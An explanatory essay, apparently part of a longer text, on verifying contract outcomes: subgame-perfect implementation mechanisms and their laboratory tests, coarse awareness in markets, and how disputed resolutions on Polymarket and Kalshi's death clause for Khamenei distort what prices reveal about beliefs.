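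The example has slightly too few outcomes to show why the lender should take everything after a default. The lender could take less then and charge up to $80 in the other states without auditing more often. With many possible outcomes, a higher fixed sum would cause default in more of them and so require more audits. Random audits would cost even less. A borrower with $80 keeps $4 by paying honestly and would keep $40 by claiming to have earned only $40 and not being audited, so auditing nine defaults in ten is just enough to deter the lie. With several lenders, or several projects at once, a simple loan may no longer be best.

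The lender therefore receives the same amount in three of the four states, even though the project's earnings in those states vary from $80 to $160. A risk-neutral investor who pays $65 for a claim that pays $76, or $32 after a default and an audit, must think a default 25 percent likely. The investor would pay the same price however they divided the remaining 75 percent among the other three states, so the price cannot reveal that division. If no audit could establish the project's earnings, nobody would lend more than $40, with the same repayment due in every state.

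### A game of reports, challenges and fines

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this reasoning in 1999. As Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) describe it in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, they argued that two people who both know a fact that affects their payoffs can often make it verifiable indirectly. The two agree in advance to play a game, of a type that Moore and Rafael Repullo devised in 1988, in which each does best by telling the truth. The court only has to record what the players say and do and collect any fines, so it never has to establish the fact itself.

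Aghion, Fehr and colleagues give an example in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. A seller will deliver a good that is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. They would like the price to be half the value, so 35 or 10. This amounts to a fixed price of 10 plus a security that pays the seller 25 if the quality is high. Both will see the quality, but no court can. They agree on these rules:

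1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If the seller accepts the announcement, they trade at 35 after "high" or 10 after "low".
2. If the seller challenges the announcement, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and receives a new offer. The price is now 75 if the buyer said "high" and 25 if the buyer said "low".
3. If the buyer accepts the new offer, the seller receives the price and the buyer's fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 25, a third party keeps both fines, and nobody gets the good.

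The table shows the payoffs, with the buyer's first and the seller's second.

| Value of good | Buyer announces | Seller accepts | Seller challenges, buyer takes the offer | Seller challenges, buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | High | 35, 35 | −30, 100 | −25, −25 |
| 70 | Low | 60, 10 | 20, 50 | −25, −25 |
| 20 | High | −15, 35 | −80, 100 | −25, −25 |
| 20 | Low | 10, 10 | −30, 50 | −25, −25 |

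We can solve the game by working backwards. If the good is worth 70 and the buyer has lied by saying "low", the buyer will respond to a challenge by taking the offer, because 20 is better than −25. The seller foresees this and challenges, earning 50 rather than 10. The buyer foresees the challenge and so tells the truth, which yields 35 rather than 20. The seller won't challenge an honest buyer, who would refuse the new offer and leave the seller with −25. If the good is worth 20, the same reasoning leads the buyer to say "low" and the seller to accept it. Game theorists call this outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best available at every point in the game, including points the players never reach.

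The same method works for any list of possible values and any price that never falls as the value rises. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening prove this in their *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021). Each new offer should lie between the value the buyer announced and the next value up, so that only a buyer who understated the value wants to take it. The lowest new offer plus the fine should be more than the highest honest price, as in the example, where 25 + 25 is more than 35.

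Ada and Ben cannot use this game. It works because a buyer offered the good at 25 would accept if it were worth 70 but not if it were worth 20, so the response reveals the quality. The best man's nerves do not change what Ada or Ben would pay for anything. They could agree that both will pay $150 to charity if their statements differ, and then neither would gain by lying if they expected the other to be honest. But if each expected the other to say "calm" regardless of the truth, neither would gain by saying anything else, and Ben would prefer that outcome. Researchers who score people's reports against one another to elicit opinions that nobody can check face the same problem. Maskin and Tirole's objection therefore applies to facts that change how much somebody wants something, but not to a pure bet.

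Hart and Moore replied in 1999 that the game may fail even for such facts if the players can renegotiate. Suppose the buyer has lied about a good worth 70 and the seller has challenged. If the buyer refuses the offer, the rules require the third party to destroy the good, but both players would rather ignore the rules and trade. A buyer who expects to get the good for less than 25 in that trade will refuse the offer. The seller then receives less than 25 and pays a fine of 25, so the seller would have done better to accept the lie and take 10.

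### Small doubts about what the other person knows

The solution also assumes that each player knows the quality, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Holdup Problem*, Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden showed that games of this type can fail to produce even approximately truthful reports when the players' information differs, however slightly. They developed the argument further with Takashi Kunimoto and Olivier Tercieux in a 2012 article.

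Suppose the two values are equally likely and each player sees a separate signal of quality that is right 95 percent of the time. The buyer sees a low signal and honestly says "low", but the seller challenges. If the seller is also honest, they must have seen a high signal. One of the two signals is wrong, and it is as likely to be the buyer's as the seller's. The good is now worth 45 to the buyer on average, so the buyer takes the offer at 25. A seller who realizes this will challenge even after a low signal, because a challenge brings 50 and silence brings 10. We therefore cannot rely on both players to act honestly. The same is true if the signals are right 99.9999 percent of the time, because although the players would seldom disagree, each signal would still be equally likely to be the wrong one when they did.

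### Laboratory tests

Aghion and colleagues had 348 students at the University of Melbourne play this game for money in 2009. Each student was a buyer or a seller for two sets of ten rounds and never met the same partner twice within a set. The good was a container of 20 colored balls, and each player privately saw one ball drawn from it. In one set, the valuable container held only red balls and the other only blue, so both players knew the value for certain. In the other set, 5 or 10 percent of the balls in each container were the wrong color.

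| | Signals always right | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with a high signal says "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Seller with a high signal challenges "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Seller with a low signal challenges "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |

The lies in the first column are surprising because the later stages of the game went almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged nearly every lie and rarely challenged the truth, and buyers who had lied took the new offer more than 90 percent of the time. Buyers lied only slightly less often with practice.

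Many buyers were afraid that the seller would challenge them for telling the truth. An honest buyer of a valuable good loses 25 if challenged, whereas a liar who gets caught still earns 20. If q is the chance of a wrongful challenge, an honest buyer earns 35 − 60q on average, so a buyer who thinks q is above 25 percent should prefer to lie even if the seller is certain to catch them. In extra sessions, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers to state their beliefs accurately. On average, buyers thought that sellers would challenge 30.4 percent of truthful "high" reports and 58.7 percent of lies, but sellers actually challenged 9.1 percent and 85.0 percent. Under the buyers' average beliefs, a buyer would expect to earn about 17 by telling the truth and 37 by lying, while at the actual challenge rates a buyer would earn about 30 and 26 on average.

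Most of the buyers who told the truth believed they would earn more by lying. They seem to have been honest because they disliked lying rather than because of the fines. An observer who assumed that everyone was maximizing their earnings would therefore have misread these buyers' beliefs.

Aghion and colleagues then changed the rules so that sellers could not challenge a "high" report. Lying fell to 7.1 percent with perfect signals among buyers who had already played ten rounds with imperfect ones. Among buyers who played with imperfect signals second, the rate was still 27 percent when 10 percent of the signals were wrong. The original game was also very sensitive to doubt, since buyers lied about as often when 1 percent of signals were wrong as when 5 percent were.

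Fehr and colleagues tested a version that added the hold-up problem. The seller could spend 30 to make a good worth 120 to the buyer, or 120 to make one worth 260. The buyer could then announce any of eleven values from 100 to 300, and the fine was 250. In theory, the seller always makes the better good, the buyer reports its value truthfully, and each earns 70.

In the first ten rounds, buyers told the truth about only 38 percent of the better goods and 30 percent of the cheaper ones. They slightly understated the value of another 54 percent of the better goods and 61 percent of the cheaper ones, and sellers did not challenge most of these small lies. The sellers had good reason not to, because buyers rejected the new offer after 64 of the 79 challenges to a lie, which left both players with a fine and no trade.

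Refusing was a cheap way to take revenge. A buyer who said that a good worth 260 was worth 240 could still buy it for 245 after a challenge, a gain of 15. By refusing, the buyer gave up the 15 but reduced the seller's earnings by 745, or about two cents for every dollar of harm. In Aghion and colleagues' experiment, revenge cost the buyer 60 cents for every dollar, and few buyers took revenge. Two weeks before their own experiment, Fehr and colleagues had given the students a questionnaire about how they respond to hostile acts. Buyers who were more inclined to retaliate told more small lies, presumably because they expected to refuse the offer and thought that sellers would guess this.

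A buyer and seller together earned an average of 7 per round, while theory predicts they would earn 90 without the game. For the next ten rounds, either player could opt out, and at least one did so in 65 percent of pairs. Neither a smaller fine nor lower prices for buyers whom the seller did not challenge solved the problem, and roughly two thirds of pairs still opted out.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) report that a later redesign did better, with high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. The buyer and the seller both announce the value, and if their announcements differ, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. The seller therefore faces no new fine if the buyer refuses, and is angrier about the buyer's lie after paying for it. In the original game, a seller who was sure that the buyer would refuse would challenge a report of 240 only if they were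 willing to give up $1.27 for each dollar that the buyer lost. By the formulas in Fehr and colleagues' appendix, the redesign reduces this to 52 cents if the prices and the buyer's fine stay the same. The appendix also shows that with some combinations of temperaments, both players may announce the same false value because each expects the other to.

These experiments help explain why such games are rare in real contracts. The players were students following rules somebody else wrote, so the results do not show that the games could never work. Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that people who design their own contract would discuss how to play the game, which might reduce the fear of wrongful challenges.

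### Events nobody has thought of

Ada and Ben could say what they disagreed about. A contract cannot name an event that nobody has thought of, although it may still cover some of the consequences. Maskin and Tirole argued that people need not describe future events if they can foresee how those events might affect their payoffs. The buyer in the game reports only whether the good is worth 70 or 20, so the contract also covers a loss of value from a cause that nobody imagined, but not a kind of gain or loss that nobody imagined.

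Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Financial Market Equilibrium with Bounded Awareness*, distinguish restricted awareness, where a person's list of possible states leaves some out, from coarse awareness, where the person treats different states as one. Suppose a bond pays the same in a boom and a slump, while a share pays more than the bond in a boom and nothing in a slump. An investor who has never considered a slump will put everything into the share. An investor who does not distinguish booms from slumps cannot reason about an asset whose payment depends on the difference, so they buy only the bond.

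Guerdjikova and Quiggin model people with coarse awareness, who can trade only on distinctions they perceive. Every asset must make sense to at least one person, so no security can exist on a distinction that nobody draws. A distinction that only one person draws is not enough for trade either, because nobody would take the other side.

This can distort prices even if everyone's beliefs are correct. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and two people have the logarithmic utility described earlier. One will have an income of 4 in a boom and 1 in a slump, and the other will have 5 in both, so their total income is 9 in a boom and 6 in a slump. If both can tell the states apart, they share the risk. State prices are then proportional to probability divided by total income, so the risk-neutral probability of a slump is 60 percent. If the person with the steady income does not distinguish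 the states, the two cannot trade. The other person would value money in a slump four times as highly as money in a boom, so the risk-neutral probability of a slump would be 80 percent. An observer who knew both people's tastes and incomes but assumed they could trade freely would conclude that they thought a slump more likely than a boom.

Competition need not remove the distortion. Guerdjikova and Quiggin show that people with coarse awareness can stay in the market indefinitely and continue to influence prices. These people can even outlast others who draw finer distinctions but assign the wrong probabilities to them. New securities can widen awareness, as when earthquake insurance alerts a homeowner to the possibility of an earthquake, but someone must think of that possibility before the insurance can be offered.

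A court could not enforce a security that paid "if something happens that nobody had thought of", because the seller could always claim to have thought of it and the court could not establish whether that was true. Traders may also have no belief for the security's price to reveal, since someone who has never distinguished two states can have a probability for the pair without having one for either.

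## A disputed peace deal: when the price forecasts the ruling

An exchange can list a contract on a fact that would be hard to prove in court, as long as the contract names a referee whose decision is final. Traders then bet on what the referee will decide. The decision usually matches the facts, so this makes no difference, but in June 2026 it mattered a lot to people who had bet on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal".

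They traded on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Polymarket offered a separate contract for each of several deadlines, including April 30, June 15 and June 30. Traders had exchanged more than $345 million of these contracts by June 15, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). That figure counts every trade, so it doesn't measure how much people stood to win or lose.

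### The wording and the memorandum

Polymarket's rules for the contract *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* defined a permanent peace deal as an agreement stating explicitly, or in equivalent language, that hostilities between the two countries had ended or would permanently cease. Explicitly temporary agreements, such as an extension of the two-week ceasefire announced on April 7, did not count. Either both countries had to sign or formally adopt a written text, or both governments had to clearly and publicly confirm that they had definitively reached a qualifying agreement. Statements about progress in negotiations were not enough.

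On June 14 President Trump announced on social media that the deal with Iran was complete. Iran's top security body then said that both sides had settled on a memorandum of understanding, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The memorandum declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" and committed the two sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. It left Iran's nuclear program and the sanctions on the country for those talks.

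Traders who had bought "yes" for June 15 argued that both governments had confirmed a deal before the deadline. Traders who had bought "no" replied that an agreement to reach a final agreement is temporary. They also pointed out that Trump did not sign the memorandum until June 17 and argued that earlier statements were too vague and contradictory to count as confirmation. On the day of the signing, Trump said that if he didn't like the memorandum, the United States would go back to "dropping bombs on their head".

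The late signature does not settle the matter, because public confirmation was enough under the rules. Trump's threat is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the outcome depended on what the agreement said, not on whether the peace would last. It is harder to decide whether the agreement was "permanent". Some of the memorandum's language suggests that the two countries ended the fighting for good and left other disputes for later, and some suggests that they stopped for 60 days to see whether they could end it for good. The rules did not provide for a text that supported both readings.

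### How a vote settles a contract

Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

1. Once the outcome seems to be known, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that one too, the question goes to a vote among people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA.
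4. The owners debate the evidence online for a day or two and then vote for about two days.

Each token committed to the vote counts as one vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners. Voters can choose "yes", "no", "unknown", which splits the dollar equally between the two sides, or "too early", which leaves the contract open. Trading continues during the vote. Polymarket can also publish a clarification of the rules, which voters should consider, but it is not allowed to change the basic intent of the question.

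In the Iran case, more than 99 percent of the voting power had backed "yes" by June 17, and the final ruling was "yes". Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reports an analysis of the vote by Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300. He found that 565 people took part and that the seven largest voters, who held 50.3 percent of the votes, all voted "yes". In Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?*, he concludes that seven participants effectively decided the outcome.

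The figures do not support that conclusion on their own. If support for "yes" stayed above 99 percent, "yes" would also have won among the other voters, by about 49 to 1. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share required to win at 65 percent, so the seven would also have needed other votes. But the smaller voters may have followed the larger ones to avoid losing tokens for being in the minority. A group of losing bettors has threatened to sue Polymarket.

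### What voters have at stake

Polymarket argues that the penalty for losing voters keeps them honest by creating "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome" (quoted in Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). Like the fine that Ada and Ben considered paying if their statements differed, the penalty works only if each voter expects the others to report the facts.

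Voters may also have bet on the contract they are ruling on. For *Barron's*, Devor examined a random sample of 50 votes and found that in 36 of them, at least one voter had a live bet on the outcome. All of these voters voted for the side they had bet on. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found such a voter in only about one dispute in five, perhaps because it linked votes to bets differently. The analysis also found that the ten largest accounts held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

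A voter whose vote matches their bet may be sincere, since someone who thinks the answer is "yes" has reason both to buy "yes" and to vote for it. But the bet also gives them a financial reason not to change their mind during the debate. One prominent voter, who admitted to regularly voting on contracts he had bet on, told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Devor that the votes *Barron's* had identified did not change any result.

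The winnings from a large enough bet could pay for a takeover of the vote. When the true answer is already clear, the losing side of a contract sells for almost nothing, so an attacker could buy it and then vote to make it pay a dollar. Liu and colleagues compared the money bet on 3,029 challenged contracts with the value of the tokens that voters had committed at the time. For 24 of the contracts, the possible gain from a false ruling was greater than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. The attacker would also keep those tokens, because UMA penalizes only the voters who lose.

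### What the price measures

Suppose that traders care only about their average profit, and that they put the chance that the event happened at π. Let *a* be the chance that the referee says "yes" if it did happen, and *b* the chance that the referee says "yes" if it did not. The contract pays a dollar after a "yes", whether or not the "yes" is correct, so its price should be

price = π × a + (1 − π) × b.

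Both kinds of error occur. In March 2025 traders could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters ruled "yes", although Liu and colleagues report that the two countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. Errors like this make *b* greater than zero. In June 2026 the voters ruled on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, had sold any by May 31. It had sold some in May but did not disclose the sale until after the deadline. "No" won with 98.6 percent of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). If the sale itself was the event, that ruling was the kind of error that makes *a* less than one.

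An observer who knows *a* and *b* can rearrange the equation to find the belief:

π = (price − b) / (a − b).

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, a price of 0.58 implies a belief of 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. A report that raises the traders' belief by 10 percentage points raises the price by only 8 cents. If *a* and *b* were equal, news about the event would not move the price at all.

Usually an observer has only a rough idea of *a* and *b*. Suppose that *a* could be anything from 0.7 to 1 and *b* anything from 0 to 0.3. The belief implied by a price of 0.58 is lowest when the referee is generous with "yes" (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.3), at 0.28/0.7 = 0.40. It is highest when the referee is strict (*a* = 0.7, *b* = 0), at 0.58/0.7 = 0.83. Other prices give these ranges:

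| Price | Lowest belief that fits | Highest belief that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 1 |

A price near 0 or 1 seems to give a precise measure of traders' belief about an event only if the observer assumes that the referee seldom errs. Devor describes a contract on whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On March 29, the price of "yes" climbed as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news of a conversation, apparently because a voter with about a tenth of the voting power had announced a vote for "yes". Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, the price collapsed, and the contract settled as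 "no". If traders at the peak thought that the voters were certain to rule "yes" if the leaders had talked, and 95 percent likely to do so if they hadn't, a price of 96.5 cents implied only a 30 percent belief that the conversation had happened.

In the Iran case it isn't clear what would count as the event happening, so each possible outcome should have its own probability of a "yes" ruling. Suppose that before the announcement, traders saw a 10 percent chance of a full treaty, a 40 percent chance of an interim memorandum and a 50 percent chance of no deal. A treaty would certainly count, no deal would certainly not, and a memorandum would count with probability *r*. The price would be 0.1 + 0.4*r*, which is 46 cents if *r* is 0.9 and 14 cents if *r* is 0.1. The traders' view of the diplomacy is the same in both cases, but a reader who took the price as the chance of a full treaty would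 be far off in the first and nearly right in the second. Once the memorandum was public, the price would be *r*, a forecast of the vote.

A bettor whom Ynet calls B. lost 100,000 shekels by treating the question of whether there was peace and the question of how Polymarket would rule as the same. B. believed the two countries could not reach a permanent peace before settling the nuclear issue, and held on to "no" after the price moved, trusting that Polymarket would not settle the contract as "yes". B. may have been right about the peace, since Ynet reported that both sides continued to attack after the ruling.

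Contracts with different deadlines can reveal more about the vote. The June 30 contract did not depend on whether the governments had confirmed the deal in time, because Trump signed it on June 17. Suppose that during the vote the June 30 contract cost 80 cents and the June 15 contract 60 cents, and that nobody expected another agreement that month. Traders would then have seen an 80 percent chance that voters would count the deal as permanent and, if they did, a 75 percent chance (60/80) that they would also accept the timing. Neither figure is the chance that the war was over. Bloomberg Tax says the announcement brought some relief to share and bond prices. Those prices did not depend on the vote, but they respond to many things besides Iran.

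The formula also leaves out the cost of waiting. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues that traders pay less than a dollar even for a contract they are almost sure will pay, because their money is locked up until the contract settles and the platform might fail. If these concerns lowered the price by 3 percent in the example above, a price of 58 cents would imply a belief of 62 percent instead of 60.

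### How often people dispute a contract

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) covers 529,408 Polymarket contracts. Traders challenged the proposed answer in 1,634 of them, or about one in 320, and those contracts accounted for 8.6 percent of the money traded. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports challenges to about 1 percent of the answers proposed by November 2025. Polymarket's own figure is lower, at 0.21 percent of contracts over 12 months, because it includes only disputes that reached a vote.

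Most of these votes were about timing rather than the meaning of a word. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 of them and found that 54 percent ended in "too early", which means somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. Another 25 percent ended in "yes", 19 percent in "no" and 2 percent in "unknown".

The chance of a dispute depends heavily on the source that settles the contract. Mahrous found these rates:

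| Source | Share of contracts disputed |
|---|---|
| Price feed recorded on a blockchain | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry figures, such as box-office trackers | 3.79% |

The last rate rests on only 18 disputes. For most contracts, then, *a* is probably close to 1 and *b* close to 0, and the price is a fair guide to belief. But an absence of disputes does not prove this, because there may have been wrong answers that nobody thought worth posting a $750 bond to dispute.

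There is less evidence on how far prices move when the wording is in doubt. Nechepurenko planned to study prices around disputes but did not do so. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found that people still traded 2,347 of 2,358 disputed contracts in the 24 hours after a challenge. Prices in those hours partly reflect how traders expect the referee to rule, so quoting them as the odds of the event is likely to mislead people.

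### Clearer wording, appeals and named sources

Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, decides disputes itself. It told Devor that it avoids them by writing contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios". Good drafting seems to help. Mahrous compared disputed contracts with similar undisputed ones and found that each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23 percent higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with a clause about special cases had higher odds of a dispute than those without one, probably because people write such clauses when they expect trouble. Among contracts with such clauses, those with fuller coverage had fewer disputes.

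Rules can't cover every scenario, though. The Iran rules included a definition, an exclusion with an example, two ways to qualify and a list of sources, and the diplomats still produced a text that supported both sides. A platform can clarify the rules later, and Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications up to November 2025. But a clarification can decide who wins after people have placed their bets, as happened in the Trump–Xi contract.

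Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could take the tokens of those who voted for a false answer. Voters would also receive a reward for checking the evidence. In simulations based on past disputes, $120 per contract was enough in 99 percent of cases if checking cost each voter about a dollar. If a reviewer corrected four out of five errors in the earlier example, *a* would rise from 0.9 to 0.98 and *b* would fall from 0.1 to 0.02. A price of 58 cents would then imply a belief of 58 percent.

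An appeal can correct a ruling only if there is a right answer, so Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous contracts from their proposal. One of their examples is a 2025 contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Traders could all see the photographs but disagreed about whether his outfit was a suit. A second reviewer could have given a second opinion, and the price would have become a forecast of that opinion.

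A contract can avoid such arguments by naming a source and paying on whatever the source publishes. Even a price feed is not entirely safe, since Mahrous cites evidence that traders manipulated the settlement of five-minute bitcoin contracts, though not of fifteen-minute ones. Naming a source also changes the event that the contract covers. One Polymarket contract concerns the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor. It pays if, by the end of 2026, coins leave a wallet that Arkham, a company that traces cryptocurrency, labels as Satoshi's. The contract would not pay if Satoshi spent coins from a wallet that Arkham had not labeled, but it would pay if somebody else spent coins from a wallet labeled by mistake, unless Arkham corrected the label.

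The contract still ended up in a dispute. By early December, people had challenged two proposals to settle it as "yes", and it remained open, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. If Arkham shut down permanently, the rules would fall back on a consensus of credible sources, and somebody would have to decide whether there was a consensus.

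## A leader's death: an event excluded by law

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the American and Israeli strikes that began on February 28, 2026, and Iranian state media confirmed his death the next day. A security on his death would have been easy to settle, but US rules kept regulated exchanges from offering one. The exchange Kalshi had instead listed a contract on whether he would leave office, with an exception for death. When he died, many traders expected a dollar per contract, but they learned that they would get roughly what it had been worth before he died.

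### Why the law forbids some bets

People have objected to bets on strangers' deaths for a long time. In 1774 the British Parliament banned life insurance for buyers with no interest in the insured person's life, because people were using policies on public figures as wagers.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that list event contracts. In 2010, Congress gave it the power to block contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's 2011 rule banned the five named categories outright. According to the law firm Cahill, the rule did not define them or specifically require the agency to consider the public interest first. Congress has also banned futures on onions and on film box-office receipts, which have nothing to do with violence.

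In *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, a rule proposed in June 2026, the CFTC explained its objections to contracts on terrorism, assassination and war. The most obvious is that someone might cause the event in order to collect the payout. If a security costs 5 cents and pays $1 when the event happens, a person able to cause the event could buy it first and collect twenty times the price.

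The CFTC also fears that such contracts would tempt people to sell secrets. An official with a security clearance could trade on a planned operation, and foreign intelligence services could watch for such trades or bribe the official for a tip. In April 2026 the CFTC charged a US service member with using confidential information about a military operation to trade contracts related to Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, on a platform not registered with the agency.

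People planning an attack might also trade to mislead, buying "no" to lower the price and draw the authorities' attention elsewhere. Finally, the CFTC considers it wrong to profit from a possible assassination. This objection would hold even if the bet affected no one's safety. It also applies beyond contracts on death. 404 Media called betting on world events "absurd" and "grotesque" while discussing the clause Kalshi had written to prevent profits from death.

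### The Policy Analysis Market

The Policy Analysis Market, the best-known attempt to use such prices in government, ended before anyone had traded. It was a project of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to forecast political, economic and military trends in eight Middle Eastern countries. Traders could have bet on combinations of events, such as whether unrest in one country would rise if the United States withdrew troops from another.

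A sample screen on the project's website mentioned the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as a government betting parlor on terrorism. The Pentagon canceled it the next day.

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, replied that the examples on the screen were illustrations and that the project was mainly about broad trends. He argued that the stakes would have been too small to pay for an attack, and that the government could hide sensitive prices from the public. He also thought attempts to manipulate the price would attract better-informed traders who could profit by correcting it. These replies address the fear of rewarding terrorists better than the objection that such bets are offensive at any size.

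### Kalshi's exception for death

Kalshi listed its contract in January 2026 under the title "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" Under the terms, if he left solely because he had died, Kalshi would pay both sides "based upon the last traded price (prior to the death)", although, as InGame pointed out, a plain reading of the title suggests that his death would count as a "yes". The payout clause, reproduced in Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, also let Kalshi set that price aside if it considered the price unfair, in which case a review committee would divide the money.

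Suppose a trader bought "yes" at 15 cents and the last price was 20 cents. If Khamenei had resigned, the trader would have received a dollar. Because he died, the trader receives 20 cents under the clause, and the person holding "no" receives the other 80.

Trading continued after the first reports of the leader's death, until Kalshi paused the market. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote that "we don't list markets directly tied to death" and that the rules existed to stop people profiting from it. He said Kalshi would use the last price before the first strike and refund anyone who had bought after that. Michigan Public (2026) described messages that promised users the last price before the death was confirmed, which could differ from the price before the first strike.

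Traders were furious, partly because Kalshi had promoted the market heavily on social media for days. Those who had bet that Khamenei would be gone by February 28 made little, according to DL News, and Mansour apologized to users. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi filed an amendment with the CFTC on March 2 to add the last-price rule to its general rulebook. Traders also filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. They accuse Kalshi of failing to disclose the clause adequately until tensions had risen, according to Miller (2026) in *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over Khamenei Prediction Market*. Miller puts trading volume at about $54 million and DeFi Rate puts it at $21.7 million, perhaps because they counted different deadlines.

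### What the price revealed

Let L be the probability that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline, and D the probability that he dies in office before it. The contract pays 1 if he leaves alive, nothing if he stays, and its own last price if he dies. If traders care only about their average profit, and the price does not change before a death, the price p must satisfy

p = L × 1 + D × p + (1 − L − D) × 0.

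Moving the term with D to the left gives p × (1 − D) = L, and so

p = L / (1 − D).

This is the probability that he leaves alive, given that he does not die in office. The statistician Bruno de Finetti defined conditional probabilities by bets of this kind, which the parties call off if a stated condition fails.

Very different beliefs produce the same price:

| Leaves alive | Dies in office | Stays in office | Price |
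|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

In all four rows, he is four times as likely to stay as to leave alive. The price reveals only that ratio, not the probability that he dies. Reading 20 cents as a 20 percent chance of a new leader would be correct in the first row, but in the third row the chance is 60 percent.

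Outside knowledge can supply some of the information missing from the price. Khamenei was 86, and roughly one man in ten of that age dies within a year. If a one-year contract cost 20 cents and an observer was sure that traders were considering only natural death, the second row would be a reasonable guess at their beliefs. It would be a poor guess if bombers were on the way, and the observer could not tell from the price alone which situation applied.

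The calculation assumes that traders value a dollar equally whether the leader leaves or stays. If they valued it twice as much after a forced exit, a price of 0.20 would imply odds of 1 to 8, rather than 1 to 4, that he leaves alive instead of staying.

The assumption that no news arrives before a death is more doubtful. A leader seldom dies in an airstrike without some warning, and the same crisis may make traders think he is more likely to flee or resign. If *m* is the average last price that traders expect in the event of his death, the formula becomes

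p = L + D × m.

With the beliefs in the third row and an *m* of 0.40, the price is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.30. Death now affects the price, but only because traders expect the contract's value to rise beforehand. An observer would have to know *m* to learn anything about D.

The exact cutoff also matters because news can arrive before it. Suppose everyone has heard that the leader is dead, but the exchange will pay the last price before official confirmation. Then L is 0 and D is 1, and the equation reduces to p = p. Any price satisfies it, whether 10 cents or 90, because each trader is betting only on what the next one will pay. A few late purchases could then set the payment for everyone. Using a price from before the first strike avoids this, provided nobody trading then knew the strike was coming.

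### How to rebuild a banned security

Traders can recover the missing price if they have access to a second contract. Suppose a platform outside the CFTC's control sells one that pays a dollar if the leader leaves office for any reason, including death. It costs 60 cents, while the contract with the death exception costs 20. A trader who buys the first and sells the second pays a net 40 cents.

If the leader stays, neither contract pays. If he leaves alive, the dollar from one covers the debt on the other. If he dies, the trader collects a dollar and owes 20 cents. The pair therefore pays 80 cents on his death and nothing otherwise, as long as the last price is still 20 cents. Since 40 cents buys 80, a security that paid a full dollar on his death would cost 50 cents. In general, if the unrestricted contract costs *u*,

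D = (u − p) / (1 − p).

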